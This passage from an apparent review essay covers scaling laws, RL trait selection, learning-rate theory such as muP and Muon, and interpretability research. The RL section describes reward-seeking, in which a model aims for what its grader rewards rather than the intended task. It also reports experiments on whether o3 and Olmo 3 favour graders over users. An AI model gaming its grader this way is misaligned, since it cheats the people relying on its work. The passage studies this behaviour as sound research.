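They also measured how uncertain the next token remains when a reader knows the previous *n* tokens. The uncertainty above its minimum falls in proportion to 1/*n*^γ. Putting *n** in place of *n* gives the scaling law:

loss above the minimum ∝ 1/*P*^(γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of children's stories that language models wrote, β was 0.88 and γ was 0.325, so the predicted exponent was 0.185. With ten times as much text, a model should be able to use a context 3.7 times as long, and its loss above the minimum should fall by about 35%. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141, so ten times as much text should lower that loss by about 28%.

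The team then trained small transformers on different amounts of each text. The measured exponents matched the predictions, within the margins of error, over most of the range for the stories and all of it for Wikipedia. The theory also predicted that the learning curves for different context lengths would fall on a single curve after rescaling, and they did. The team had not adjusted any constants to fit the learning curves, so these results are better evidence than a successful fit would be.

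The calculation still requires trained models. There are too many possible contexts to count, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of models they had already trained on the same text. Different architectures gave similar values, which supports treating γ as a property of the text. The theory also assumes that a model quickly learns to use all the context within reach. The experiments support this assumption for the transformers they tested, but they expect it to fail for shallow networks.

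The usable context in these experiments was a few dozen tokens. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can accept contexts of 100,000 or more, and nobody has shown that the same formula holds at that scale. Even if it does, it gives only the exponent for data. Two architectures could share that exponent and still have very different losses, so a developer couldn't use the formula to choose between them.

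### Which traits will spread?

Developers also want to predict a model's character, such as whether it will flatter users or cheat on tests. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for studying why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework, called Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the pressures behind these changes as measurable quantities. These measurements give researchers a common way to compare and test the verbal arguments that now dominate the subject.

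The simplest case of selection is easy to calculate. Suppose a model shows a trait in a share *p* of its attempts, and those attempts earn Δ more reward on average than the others. If training follows the slope of the average reward, each step changes the log-odds of the trait, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), by

η × *p*(1 − *p*) × Δ

where η is the learning rate. A trait spreads if it earns more reward, but the factor *p*(1 − *p*) makes the start very slow for rare traits. It is 0.25 when half the attempts show the trait, about 0.01 when one in a hundred does, and 0.0001 when one in ten thousand does. Training can reinforce only what the model actually tries. The experiments in the artificial world showed something similar: below a threshold, training strengthened the model's existing habits, and above it the model adopted the better action and applied it more widely.

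Redwood Research's behavioral selection model describes the same two influences in words. A pattern of thought spreads to the extent that it leads to behavior that gets it selected, and its likelihood beforehand also affects the outcome. In the goblin case, staff could have measured both influences before training by counting how often the model mentioned the creatures and comparing the reward for outputs with and without them. They would probably then have expected the habit to grow under the Nerdy personality. But the equation covers only one kind of situation, so they couldn't have used it to predict that the habit would spread to ordinary conversations.

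Apollo Research's framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader will reward and aims for that instead of the intended task.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a model tries reward-seeking in one of every 10,000 attempts in any environment, and in each environment it also tries a trick that works only there in one of every 100. With a single environment, training reinforces the trick 100 times as often as reward-seeking. With 1,000 environments and the same total number of attempts, training reinforces each trick a thousandth as often but reward-seeking as often as before, so reward-seeking gets ten times as much reinforcement as any one trick. The two are reinforced equally at about 100 environments, or about 1,000 if reward-seeking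 is ten times rarer at the start.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar result with a toy model. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line when the starting probability of reward-seeking and the variety of training are both plotted on logarithmic scales. The argument assumes that local tricks don't carry over to other environments. But many honest skills, such as arithmetic and careful checking, carry over very well, so varied training should favor them too. Whether reward-seeking beats these skills depends on how much extra reward it earns, which can't be determined from the argument about variety.

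Apollo Research and its coauthors confirmed their framework in experiments across several reinforcement learning setups and models. It is easier to describe the pressures during a training run than to forecast the result beforehand, because both *p* and Δ change as the model learns. A trait that earns extra reward early in training may earn none once the model can do the task properly.

Evidence about reward-seeking in real models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an experiment on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of reinforcement learning. They used synthetic documents to teach each version that its grader preferred one thing and that another authority, such as its users, preferred something else. Later versions followed the grader's preference more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open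 model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Both results could be correct, since the two models were trained differently. A good theory of trait selection should be able to explain the difference from measurements of the two training runs.

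## Which training settings can be derived instead of tuned?

Forecasts from small models can be wrong when the training settings don't suit every model size, which is part of what misled Kaplan's team. Developers usually find good settings by trying different values, but they can try very few at full size. For the learning rate and a few other settings, they can partly derive good values mathematically.

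### The edge of stability

Near a minimum, the loss usually looks like a parabola. Its curvature, *c*, measures how quickly the slope changes as a parameter moves. If the parameter is off by some error, the slope is *c* times that error, so one step of gradient descent gives

new error = (1 − η*c*) × old error

With η = 0.1 and *c* = 19, each step multiplies the error by −0.9. The parameter keeps jumping across the minimum but lands closer each time, and after 50 steps the error is about 0.5% of what it was. With *c* = 21, the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps the error has grown 117-fold. The error shrinks only if *c* is below 2/η, which here is 20.

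A network's loss has a different curvature in each direction. The largest curvature, called the sharpness, limits the learning rate, which is safe only below 2 divided by the sharpness. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) showed that a learning rate can't simply be derived from this limit, because the sharpness changes during training and mostly rises. When Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained one image network with extremely small steps, its sharpness climbed from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so the highest safe learning rate fell from about 0.3 to 0.0009. Training at a rate that stayed safe throughout would have been unreasonably slow.

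Training can still work at learning rates higher than the formula allows. In a small network with a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness rose to the limit of 200, and the parameters began to swing back and forth by growing amounts, as the formula predicts. The loss jumped about 215 steps later, but training recovered. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200, and the loss kept falling over the long run, with many short rises. In another run, lowering the rate partway through made the sharpness immediately start climbing toward the new, higher limit. The learning rate therefore helps determine the sharpness that is supposed to limit it.

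Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, built on earlier work that had explained the recovery. Imagine a valley with walls that are steep at one end and gentler at the other. If *x* is the distance from the valley floor and *S* is the curvature of the walls, the loss is ½*Sx*². At *x* = 0.2 and *x* = −0.2, the pushes across the valley are opposite and cancel out. The push along the valley depends on *x*², so it is the same both times, and it points toward the gentler end. The swings therefore lower the sharpness until they die down. Averaged over the swings, the slope that gradient descent follows is

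slope of the loss + ½ × (average squared swing) × slope of the sharpness

The individual swings are often chaotic, but their average size follows from the condition that they must be just large enough to hold the sharpness at 2/η. That average can be used to calculate a smooth path, called the central flow, with no constants fitted to the run. In experiments on several kinds of network, the real parameters stayed close to the central flow, but moved away from the path for infinitely small steps once training reached the edge of stability.

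Simon and colleagues conclude that researchers now have a mathematical understanding of the learning rate in full-batch gradient descent, where every step uses all the training data. But language models train on a random batch at each step, and with random batches the sharpness does not settle at 2/η. The derivation is also informal, and nobody has a quantitative explanation of why the sharpness of realistic networks rises. Finally, a central flow describes the path training takes at a given learning rate, but doesn't identify the rate that leads to the best model.

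Theory is more directly useful for changing the batch size. According to Simon and colleagues, doubling both the batch size and the learning rate in plain gradient descent leaves the training path nearly unchanged for the same number of examples. For optimizers like Adam, the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size. A developer who raises the batch size from 256 to 1,024 would multiply the learning rate by 4 with gradient descent and by 2 with Adam. Both rules adjust a learning rate that already works, so the developer still has to find that rate first.

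### From a narrow network to a wide one

The most widely used derived rule is for changing the learning rate when a network is made wider. It depends on how Adam, the optimizer AdamW is based on, scales its updates. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size, so every parameter moves by roughly the learning rate, η, at each step, whatever the size of its gradient.

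Take one unit in a hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) that receives *n* numbers, each about 1 in size. The gradient for each weight is its input multiplied by an error signal that all the unit's weights share. Weights on positive inputs therefore move one way and weights on negative inputs move the other. If the same input comes again, all *n* changes push the unit's output in the same direction:

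change in output ≈ η × *n*

To keep this change the same at every width, the learning rate has to fall in proportion to 1/*n*. With a rate of 0.01 and a width of 256, the change is 2.56. At the same rate and a width of 4,096, it would be about 41. The network is 16 times wider, so dividing the rate by 16, to 0.000625, brings the change back to 2.56. The starting weights have random signs and partly cancel, so their sum grows only as √*n*, and they need to shrink only in proportion to 1/√*n*.

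This is one of a set of rules called the maximal update parametrization, or muP, which aims to let every layer learn as fast as it can without its outputs exploding in wide networks. The rules differ between layers and between optimizers. When the width doubles, the learning rates should change as follows:

| Weights | Adam | Plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| From the input to the first hidden layer | Stay the same | Double |
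| Between hidden layers | Halve | Stay the same |
| From the last hidden layer to the output | Halve | Halve |

Lowering a single learning rate for the whole network would not work as well. It would stop the hidden layers from changing too fast, but the table that turns words into numbers would barely learn. That table doesn't need a lower rate, because its units don't receive more inputs as the network widens.

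Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) used muP in *Tensor Programs V* to tune large models by searching for settings on small ones. In a translation experiment, they compared 5 trials on the full model with 64 trials on a model a quarter as wide, which took the same amount of computation. Over 25 repeats of each search, the median translation score was 35.00 when they tuned the full model and 35.33 when they tuned the small one. Tuning the small model was also more reliable, with a 25th percentile score of 35.27 against 33.62. Training diverged when they copied settings from the small model without muP.

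They then tuned a 13-million-parameter model and transferred its settings to BERT-large, a 350-million-parameter language model. BERT-large reached a loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 with its published settings. For a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, they tuned a model of width 256 and transferred its settings to width 4,096, as in the example above. The search used 7% as much compute as training the large model, which reached a loss of 1.98. A second model with GPT-3's original settings reached 2.03, but it used a different form of attention by mistake, and the muP model calculated with more precise numbers. The gap of 0.05 is therefore weak evidence for muP, and the translation experiment, though much smaller, is a fairer test.

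The rule gives the factor of 16, but researchers still have to find the 0.01 by trying values on the small model. Yang and colleagues also don't expect muP to transfer settings that mainly prevent overfitting, such as dropout, which switches off random units during training.

Even for the learning rate, it is surprising that transfer saves so much tuning. The best rate has to nearly stop changing at a modest width while the loss keeps improving at much larger widths, or nobody would need the large model. Yang and colleagues called this a theoretical puzzle. Simon and colleagues cite later evidence that a few statistics of the network stabilize quickly as it widens and roughly determine the best settings. But they acknowledge that the theory behind muP describes extremely wide networks and doesn't fully explain why muP works in real ones.

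### Adding layers

Depth was harder to handle than width. In a transformer, each block adds its output to a running total. If the outputs of *L* blocks were unrelated, the total would grow as √*L*, and if they all pointed the same way, it would grow as *L*. To offset this growth, a designer could multiply each output by 1/√*L* or by 1/*L*. Earlier theorists had favored 1/√*L* and argued that no rule of this kind would let settings transfer properly between networks of different depths.

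*Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested both versions on transformers with 2 to 128 layers. With 1/*L*, the best learning rate and the best size for the starting weights stayed the same at every depth. With 1/√*L*, or with muP alone, both changed with depth. The researchers named the 1/*L* version, together with matching rules for several other settings, CompleteP. They argue that it is the only version in which every layer keeps learning in a fully nonlinear way as the network deepens. In models with about 1.9 billion parameters, CompleteP needed 11.8% less computation than muP when each had its best shape, and 34.4% less when the models had 179 layers.

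CompleteP also changed the evidence on how wide a network should be relative to its depth. Many developers make their models about 100 times as wide as they are deep, partly because of Kaplan's experiments. With CompleteP, models only about 10 times as wide as deep came close to the best result. Earlier tests had disadvantaged deep networks by training them with settings that suited shallow ones. In this case theory narrowed many possible rules to two serious candidates, and experiments then favored the one that contradicted the earlier theoretical prediction.

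### Does muP work for the reason its derivation gives?

AdamW includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a fraction ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is a coefficient that developers choose. When muP lowers η for a wide network, the weights shrink more slowly unless λ rises to compensate. Several groups had found that learning rates transfer well only if λ rises enough to keep ηλ constant. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation that undermines part of the original argument for muP.

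After enough training, the weights settle at a size where growth from the updates balances shrinkage from weight decay. The size of each update relative to the weights is then proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. For example, at width 256, with η = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, √(ηλ) is about 0.032.

| | η | λ | ηλ | Relative size of updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
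| Width 256 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Width 4,096, same λ | 0.000625 | 0.1 | 0.0000625 | ¼ |
| Width 4,096, higher λ | 0.000625 | 1.6 | 0.001 | 1 |

With the higher λ, which works better, the relative updates eventually become as large as if muP had never lowered the learning rate.

Kosson and colleagues traced the problem to the derivation's assumption that the changes to a unit's weights all push its output the same way. This is true if the update comes from a single input. But in their experiments with LLaMA models, each update averaged over 1,048,576 tokens, while no layer had more than 6,144 inputs. The other tokens' contributions to an update can then outweigh a token's own contribution to the change in its output. The assumption holds early in training, when the gradients for different tokens largely agree. The paper's measurements showed that it soon fails, after which wide and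 narrow networks need relative updates of about the same size.

On this account, muP mainly gives wide networks a gentler start to training. Kosson and colleagues tested this by dropping muP and raising the learning rate exponentially from a low value. The best learning rate still transferred well between widths, although muP was slightly more stable at high rates. The usual linear increase worked less well, even when it lasted for half of training.

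The case resembles batch normalization, where the benefit was real but the first explanation was wrong. MuP's derivation has held up better because it correctly describes the start of training. But practitioners found by experiment that muP needed a particular kind of weight decay, and the theory explained this only afterward. The right weight decay also depends on the amount of data. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that when training text grows along with the model, the shrinkage of the weights per step should fall roughly as 1/width instead of staying constant.

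### Muon

Researchers have also tried to derive better optimizers. One of the most successful results is Muon, which the SmolLM3 team tried and abandoned. While gradient descent and Adam treat a layer's weights as a list of separate numbers, Muon treats them as a table, or matrix, that transforms the layer's inputs.

Suppose a layer has four weights in two rows, and their gradients are 5.05 and 4.95 in the first row, and 4.95 and 5.05 in the second. This gradient combines two patterns. In the strong one, with a strength of 10, all four weights move together. In the weak one, with a strength of 0.1, the weights on one diagonal move up while those on the other move down. The three optimizers treat the patterns very differently:

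| Optimizer | First row | Second row | Strong pattern | Weak pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 5.05, 4.95 | 4.95, 5.05 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Adam, first step | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Muon | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each optimizer multiplies these numbers by the learning rate and subtracts them from the weights. The weak pattern is almost absent from gradient descent's update and completely absent from Adam's first step. Muon gives both patterns the same strength. Any gradient matrix can be written as *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where Σ contains the strengths, and Muon uses *UV*ᵀ. Calculating this exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. It also averages gradients over recent steps. A different optimizer updates the word tables and the output layer.

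The justification comes from asking which step of a limited size lowers the loss fastest. The answer depends on the measure of size. Limiting the sum of the squared changes gives gradient descent, and limiting the largest change to any one weight gives Adam's first step. Muon's rule follows from limiting the spectral norm, which is the most that a matrix can stretch any input. This limit is sensible because it controls how much the layer's output can change, which is also muP's aim. Qiu and colleagues show that Muon's learning rate should therefore vary as the square root of the ratio of a layer's number of outputs to its number of inputs, so for a square layer it doesn't change with width. Some large Muon projects had borrowed scaling rules meant for Adam, which Qiu and colleagues say are wrong for Muon.

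This doesn't show that Muon will train a language model faster, because the argument covers only a single small step and the choice of norm is a judgment. Researchers had reported in published tests that Muon was up to twice as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) checked such claims by tuning eleven optimizers with equal care on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. For each optimizer, the team varied one setting at a time, kept any value that clearly helped, and repeated this until no further change helped.

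Many of the claimed gains came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. In a widely copied recipe from GPT-3, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, meaning AdamW needed at most 1.4 times as much text to reach the same loss. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon's speedup shrank to about 1.1 times, which saves 9% of the text, and the model did no better on standard tests. Muon also lost its lead over two similar optimizers when smaller models were trained on a lot of text. Wen and colleagues fitted a curve to their results and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

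That prediction may be too pessimistic. A full search at 1.2 billion parameters would have taken a lot of computation, so the team extrapolated the settings from smaller models and checked the extrapolation with a full search only for AdamW. Qiu and colleagues instead scaled the settings with muP and the 1/width rule for weight decay. Muon then stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly disappeared when they scaled the settings incorrectly. Small tuning errors matter because loss falls slowly as computation increases. They estimate that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in computation.

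In June 2026, Wen, Dang and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the eleven-optimizer comparison, reported in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* that Muon's gains shrink with scale under standard weight decay. Their method, Hyperball, drops weight decay and fixes the overall size of each weight matrix and each update. Muon trained models of up to 1.2 billion parameters 20% to 30% faster with Hyperball than with weight decay, which is equivalent to using about 17% to 23% less text. They also report that the settings transfer across both width and depth. The result fits Kosson's analysis well. If the relative size of updates is what matters, developers can set it directly instead of waiting for the learning rate and weight decay to balance. Microsoft's *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* presents a related method that extends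 the transfer to different amounts of training text but still needs a separate rule for depth.

All these comparisons used models far smaller than Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters and was trained with a Muon variant called MuonClip. Kimi K2 shows that Muon can train a very large model, but nobody has published a matching AdamW run, so it is unknown how much better or worse AdamW would have done. Researchers have also modified Muon's basic rule in many ways. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) lists at least seven named variants, several of which bring back Adam-style adjustments to individual weights.

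### Who uses derived rules?

Several developers document their use of muP or something close to it. Kosson and colleagues cite Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM, Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A. They also note that Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, and that the published configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest muP. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 cites *Tensor Programs V*, which OpenAI staff helped write. The citation doesn't prove that OpenAI used muP, but the successful forecast of GPT-4's loss required settings that behaved predictably as models grew.

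Developers can also choose settings without theory by finding the best ones at several small sizes, fitting a curve, and extending it, much as they do with scaling laws. According to Wen and colleagues, this is now common practice for large models. In their test of AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, settings chosen this way gave a loss within 0.003 of the best found by a full search. A derived rule removes the need to fit a curve and gives some reason to expect the trend to continue beyond the sizes anyone has tested. Kosson's results weaken the second advantage, because the reason behind the rule stops applying early in training.

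Lawrence Chan is more skeptical. In his 2026 review of the paper by Simon and colleagues, he writes that the deep learning engineers he has talked to have not found academic theories of this kind useful for large language models. He treats rules such as muP as the notable exception, but adds that people could have found them by experiment or from simple toy models. The short derivation for Adam above supports his point about toy models. But the short derivations came after a much longer mathematical analysis, and a simple argument is easier to find for a rule that people already know.

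Chan's evidence on use is informal, since he doesn't say how many engineers he spoke to or where they work, but Simon and colleagues concede much the same about daily practice. His report is also compatible with the list of models that use muP, because one team member can build the rule into the training software and everyone else can benefit without thinking about theory.

### Why Adam works so well

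Researchers still choose optimizers mainly by testing them. Adam trains language models much faster than plain gradient descent, and despite much research, they don't agree on why. One clue comes from central flows, which Cohen and colleagues used to analyze RMSProp, a version of Adam that doesn't average past gradients. They found that RMSProp adapts its steps to the local curvature and also steers toward flatter regions, where it can take larger steps. But they studied full-batch training, and Adam's advantage on language models may also have other causes.

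Word frequency is a plausible explanation for Adam's advantage over gradient descent. If one word appears a thousand times as often as another, the rare word contributes far less to the average gradient, so gradient descent adjusts the parameters specific to it very slowly. Adam removes much of this difference by rescaling each parameter's gradient. The two explanations are compatible, and a full theory would need a way to calculate how much each contributes in a given model. Until someone can do that, developers have to train models with both AdamW and a new optimizer to find out whether the new one is better.

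## How much of a trained model can researchers explain?

Even if developers could calculate every training setting, they still wouldn't know what the finished network does with its input. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to find out by studying the internal parts of trained networks. The network they have explained most fully so far can do only one kind of sum.

### A network that adds by turning

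In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers modulo 113, so that 100 plus 20 gives 7. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. The network soon memorized those pairs but got the others wrong for thousands of training steps. Then it learned to add the others too, a late improvement that researchers call grokking.

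The network had learned to turn numbers into angles. On an ordinary clock face, each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Turning by both angles gives 420°, which is 60° past a full circle, or 2 o'clock. The network represents each number *a* by the sine and cosine of an angle *wa*, and combines two numbers with identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
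sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Attention and a layer of 512 neurons carry out these multiplications approximately. The output layer then gives each possible answer *c* a score proportional to

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

which is highest, at 1, when *c* is correct.

One circle would leave very little margin for error, because the best wrong answer would score 0.9985 and the correct answer 1. The network uses five circles, and the numbers from 0 to 112 go around them 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times, respectively. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.9985 on the first circle but −0.99 on the second. If all five circles had equal weight, that answer would score about 1.4 in total, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

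Nanda and colleagues found the same five frequencies in the network's weights, and their formula accounted for about 95% of the variation in its output scores. Removing any one of the five made the network much worse, while removing all the others slightly improved it, which suggests that the explanation hadn't missed an important part of the computation. Tracking the five frequencies through training showed that the adding mechanism had formed gradually, well before the sudden improvement, which came when weight decay removed the memorized answers.

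*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that some transformers do modular addition another way. They find the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, 9 and 5 add up to 2, and their halfway point lies toward 7. The numbers 3 and 11 also add up to 2, but their halfway point lies toward 1, directly opposite 7. Each answer therefore corresponds to a line through the center, and the network only has to treat the line's two ends alike, without multiplying anything. The method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides, such as 4 and 10, because their halfway point is at the center, so the networks use several circles.

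Networks with ordinary attention learned the first algorithm, and networks whose attention was fixed to weight both numbers equally learned the second. Some networks in between used both at once. The two algorithms give the same answers, so researchers can't tell which one a network uses by checking its sums. They have to look at the network's scores, which depend on the distance between the two numbers only under the second algorithm.

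This transformer has more than 200,000 parameters, while the network that the Alignment Research Center could only partly explain has 432, so size was not the main obstacle. The center had set itself a harder task, and modular addition has a neat mathematical structure that made the transformer's mechanism easier to recognize. Most of what a language model learns has no such structure.

### More features than neurons

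Larger networks are hard to explain one neuron at a time because some neurons fire for several unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons *polysemantic*. In an early image model called InceptionV1, one neuron fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, one fired for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied a possible cause in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A network may need to represent more features than it has neurons. It can do this through superposition, in which each feature has a direction in the space of neuron activity instead of its own neuron, and the directions overlap.

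Suppose a layer has two neurons and the data contain five features. The network can arrange the features in five directions, 72° apart, like the points of a star. The next layer reads a feature by measuring how far the activity points in its direction. When one feature is present at strength 1, its reading is 1, its two neighbors' readings are 0.31, and the other two are −0.81. The next layer can subtract 0.31 from every reading and replace negative results with zero, which leaves only the correct feature. But if two features that are not neighbors occur together, the same procedure removes both and leaves the one between them. The arrangement works only if features rarely occur together. In the toy models, training produced it when the features were rare enough.

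*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, the observation that a single neuron fires for seemingly unrelated inputs, from superposition, which is one possible reason for it. A comment on that article suggests another possible reason, which is that the observer lacks the concept that connects the inputs. For example, a neuron that tracked entropy would respond both when a gas warmed up and when two gases mixed, and an observer who had never heard of entropy would think these inputs were unrelated.

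If the features are directions, researchers need a way to find them. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity, *x*, from a long list of directions *d*:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant, and each *f* is a non-negative number that shows how strongly one feature is present. Training reduces the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the *f*s. The penalty pushes most of the *f*s to zero, so each piece of text activates only a few features.

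*Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) used this method to decompose a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew. A rater who did not know which were which scored the features far higher for interpretability than the neurons. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

The method worked less well on larger models. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. Replacing one layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction reduced GPT-4's performance to about that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. Teams that mapped the same model got different features, according to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. A feature that seemed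 to represent God might actually fire on any vaguely awe-inspiring text. Sparse autoencoders also find features that look meaningful in transformers with random parameters, and the usual summary scores often can't distinguish these from features that training produced.

### Tracing one answer at a time

Even a perfect list of features doesn't show how a model gets from a question to an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Anthropic's researchers developed to show this. They trained a sparse substitute for the parts of a language model that process each token separately. For a given prompt, they could then calculate how much each active feature contributed to every later one, and draw the result as a graph.

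In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model reached its answer through Texas rather than through a memorized link from Dallas to Austin.

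Claude 3.5 Haiku also added ordinary numbers by a method of its own. For 36 + 59, one path estimated the sum, and another determined that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do.

Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. The graphs leave out much of the computation. For an 18-layer test model, the largest substitute picked the same next token as the original on only half of the prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add an error term that corrects everything the substitute got wrong, but nobody can interpret that term. They also copy the attention patterns from the original, so the graph can't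 explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. Even a prompt of a few dozen words took hours to analyze.

OpenAI tried to make the model itself easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. They looked for the smallest circuit that could do a simple task, replacing everything outside it with its average activity. The circuits were about a sixteenth the size of circuits in ordinary models with a similar loss.

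One of these circuits determines whether a piece of text ends with a single or a double quotation mark. Two neurons in an early layer detect whether a quotation mark is present and which kind it is. Later, one attention head finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the text. The researchers could follow every connection. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of the same ability, which rules out training a leading model this way.

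### Are the neurons readable after all?

In early 2026 some researchers went back to analyzing neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that neurons gave as sparse a description of a language model as autoencoder features did, and presented a method for tracing circuits directly from neuron to neuron.

In October, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* made a much stronger claim. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, helped find some of the original evidence for superposition and now thinks that he and most of the field misread it. The cat-and-car neuron, for example, responds to V shapes. According to the Hindustan Times, it also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a Doberman's face or a snail's shell.

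Cammarata calls his alternative *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and, as it learns, comes to detect related things too. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated.

If superposition is the right explanation of the two, a network that is short of neurons should pack unrelated things together. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the small ones had broader categories. For example, a small network might have one neuron for cars where a large one had several for different kinds. In the original model's last layer, he had found almost no neurons that were easy to interpret. With a better architecture, but the same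 size and training data, he judged 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret. Designers had made the architectural changes to help deep layers learn, and the easier interpretation was a side effect.

For language models, he gives rougher figures:

| Model | What was judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, in 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | About 1.7% interpretable, by the most generous measure |
| GPT-2 XL, in 2026 | A random sample of 500 neurons | About 70% have one main meaning |
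| Qwen3-32B, in 2026 | Neuron poles, in preliminary audits | About 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained |

With 500 neurons, chance alone could shift the 70% by about four percentage points either way, so the sample is large enough. The choice of how to judge a neuron creates much more uncertainty. The 1.7% comes from *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI. GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron, then used it to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each word. For 1.7% of the neurons, the predictions captured at least about half of the variation. The 70% was based on whether a neuron has one main meaning, which it could easily have even if no one could predict its activity that well.

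The 90% figure involves another change of unit, because it counts poles rather than whole neurons. Neurons in Qwen3-32B have gates, like the SwiGLU layers described earlier, and their output can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Each of these directions is called a *pole*. A neuron that does a different job at each pole counts as two poles with one job each, although someone counting neurons might say it had two jobs. thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that nobody has made a like-for-like comparison showing a rise from 1.7% to 90%.

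Cammarata used AI tools to help label the neurons. He writes that the result depends on how much weight to give weak activations and on what counts as one thing, and he asks readers to treat the figures as a rough guide. He also describes how a tool can make a neuron look messier than it is. One tool gave several unrelated functions for a neuron that responds to the Titanic. The neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next, which the tool didn't detect because it analyzed only earlier words. Another neuron fired on "pr", on apparently random strings in web addresses, and on some Bengali. The strings were encoded words containing "pr", and the Bengali also contained "pr" once he translated it.

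These are good observations, but the freedom to redescribe a neuron also makes the claim hard to refute. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay, describes a hypothetical neuron that fires for red sports cars, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all of which Italy produces. People can find something in common among almost any list of objects if they look long enough. To show that a description is right, a researcher has to use it to predict what else will make the neuron fire.

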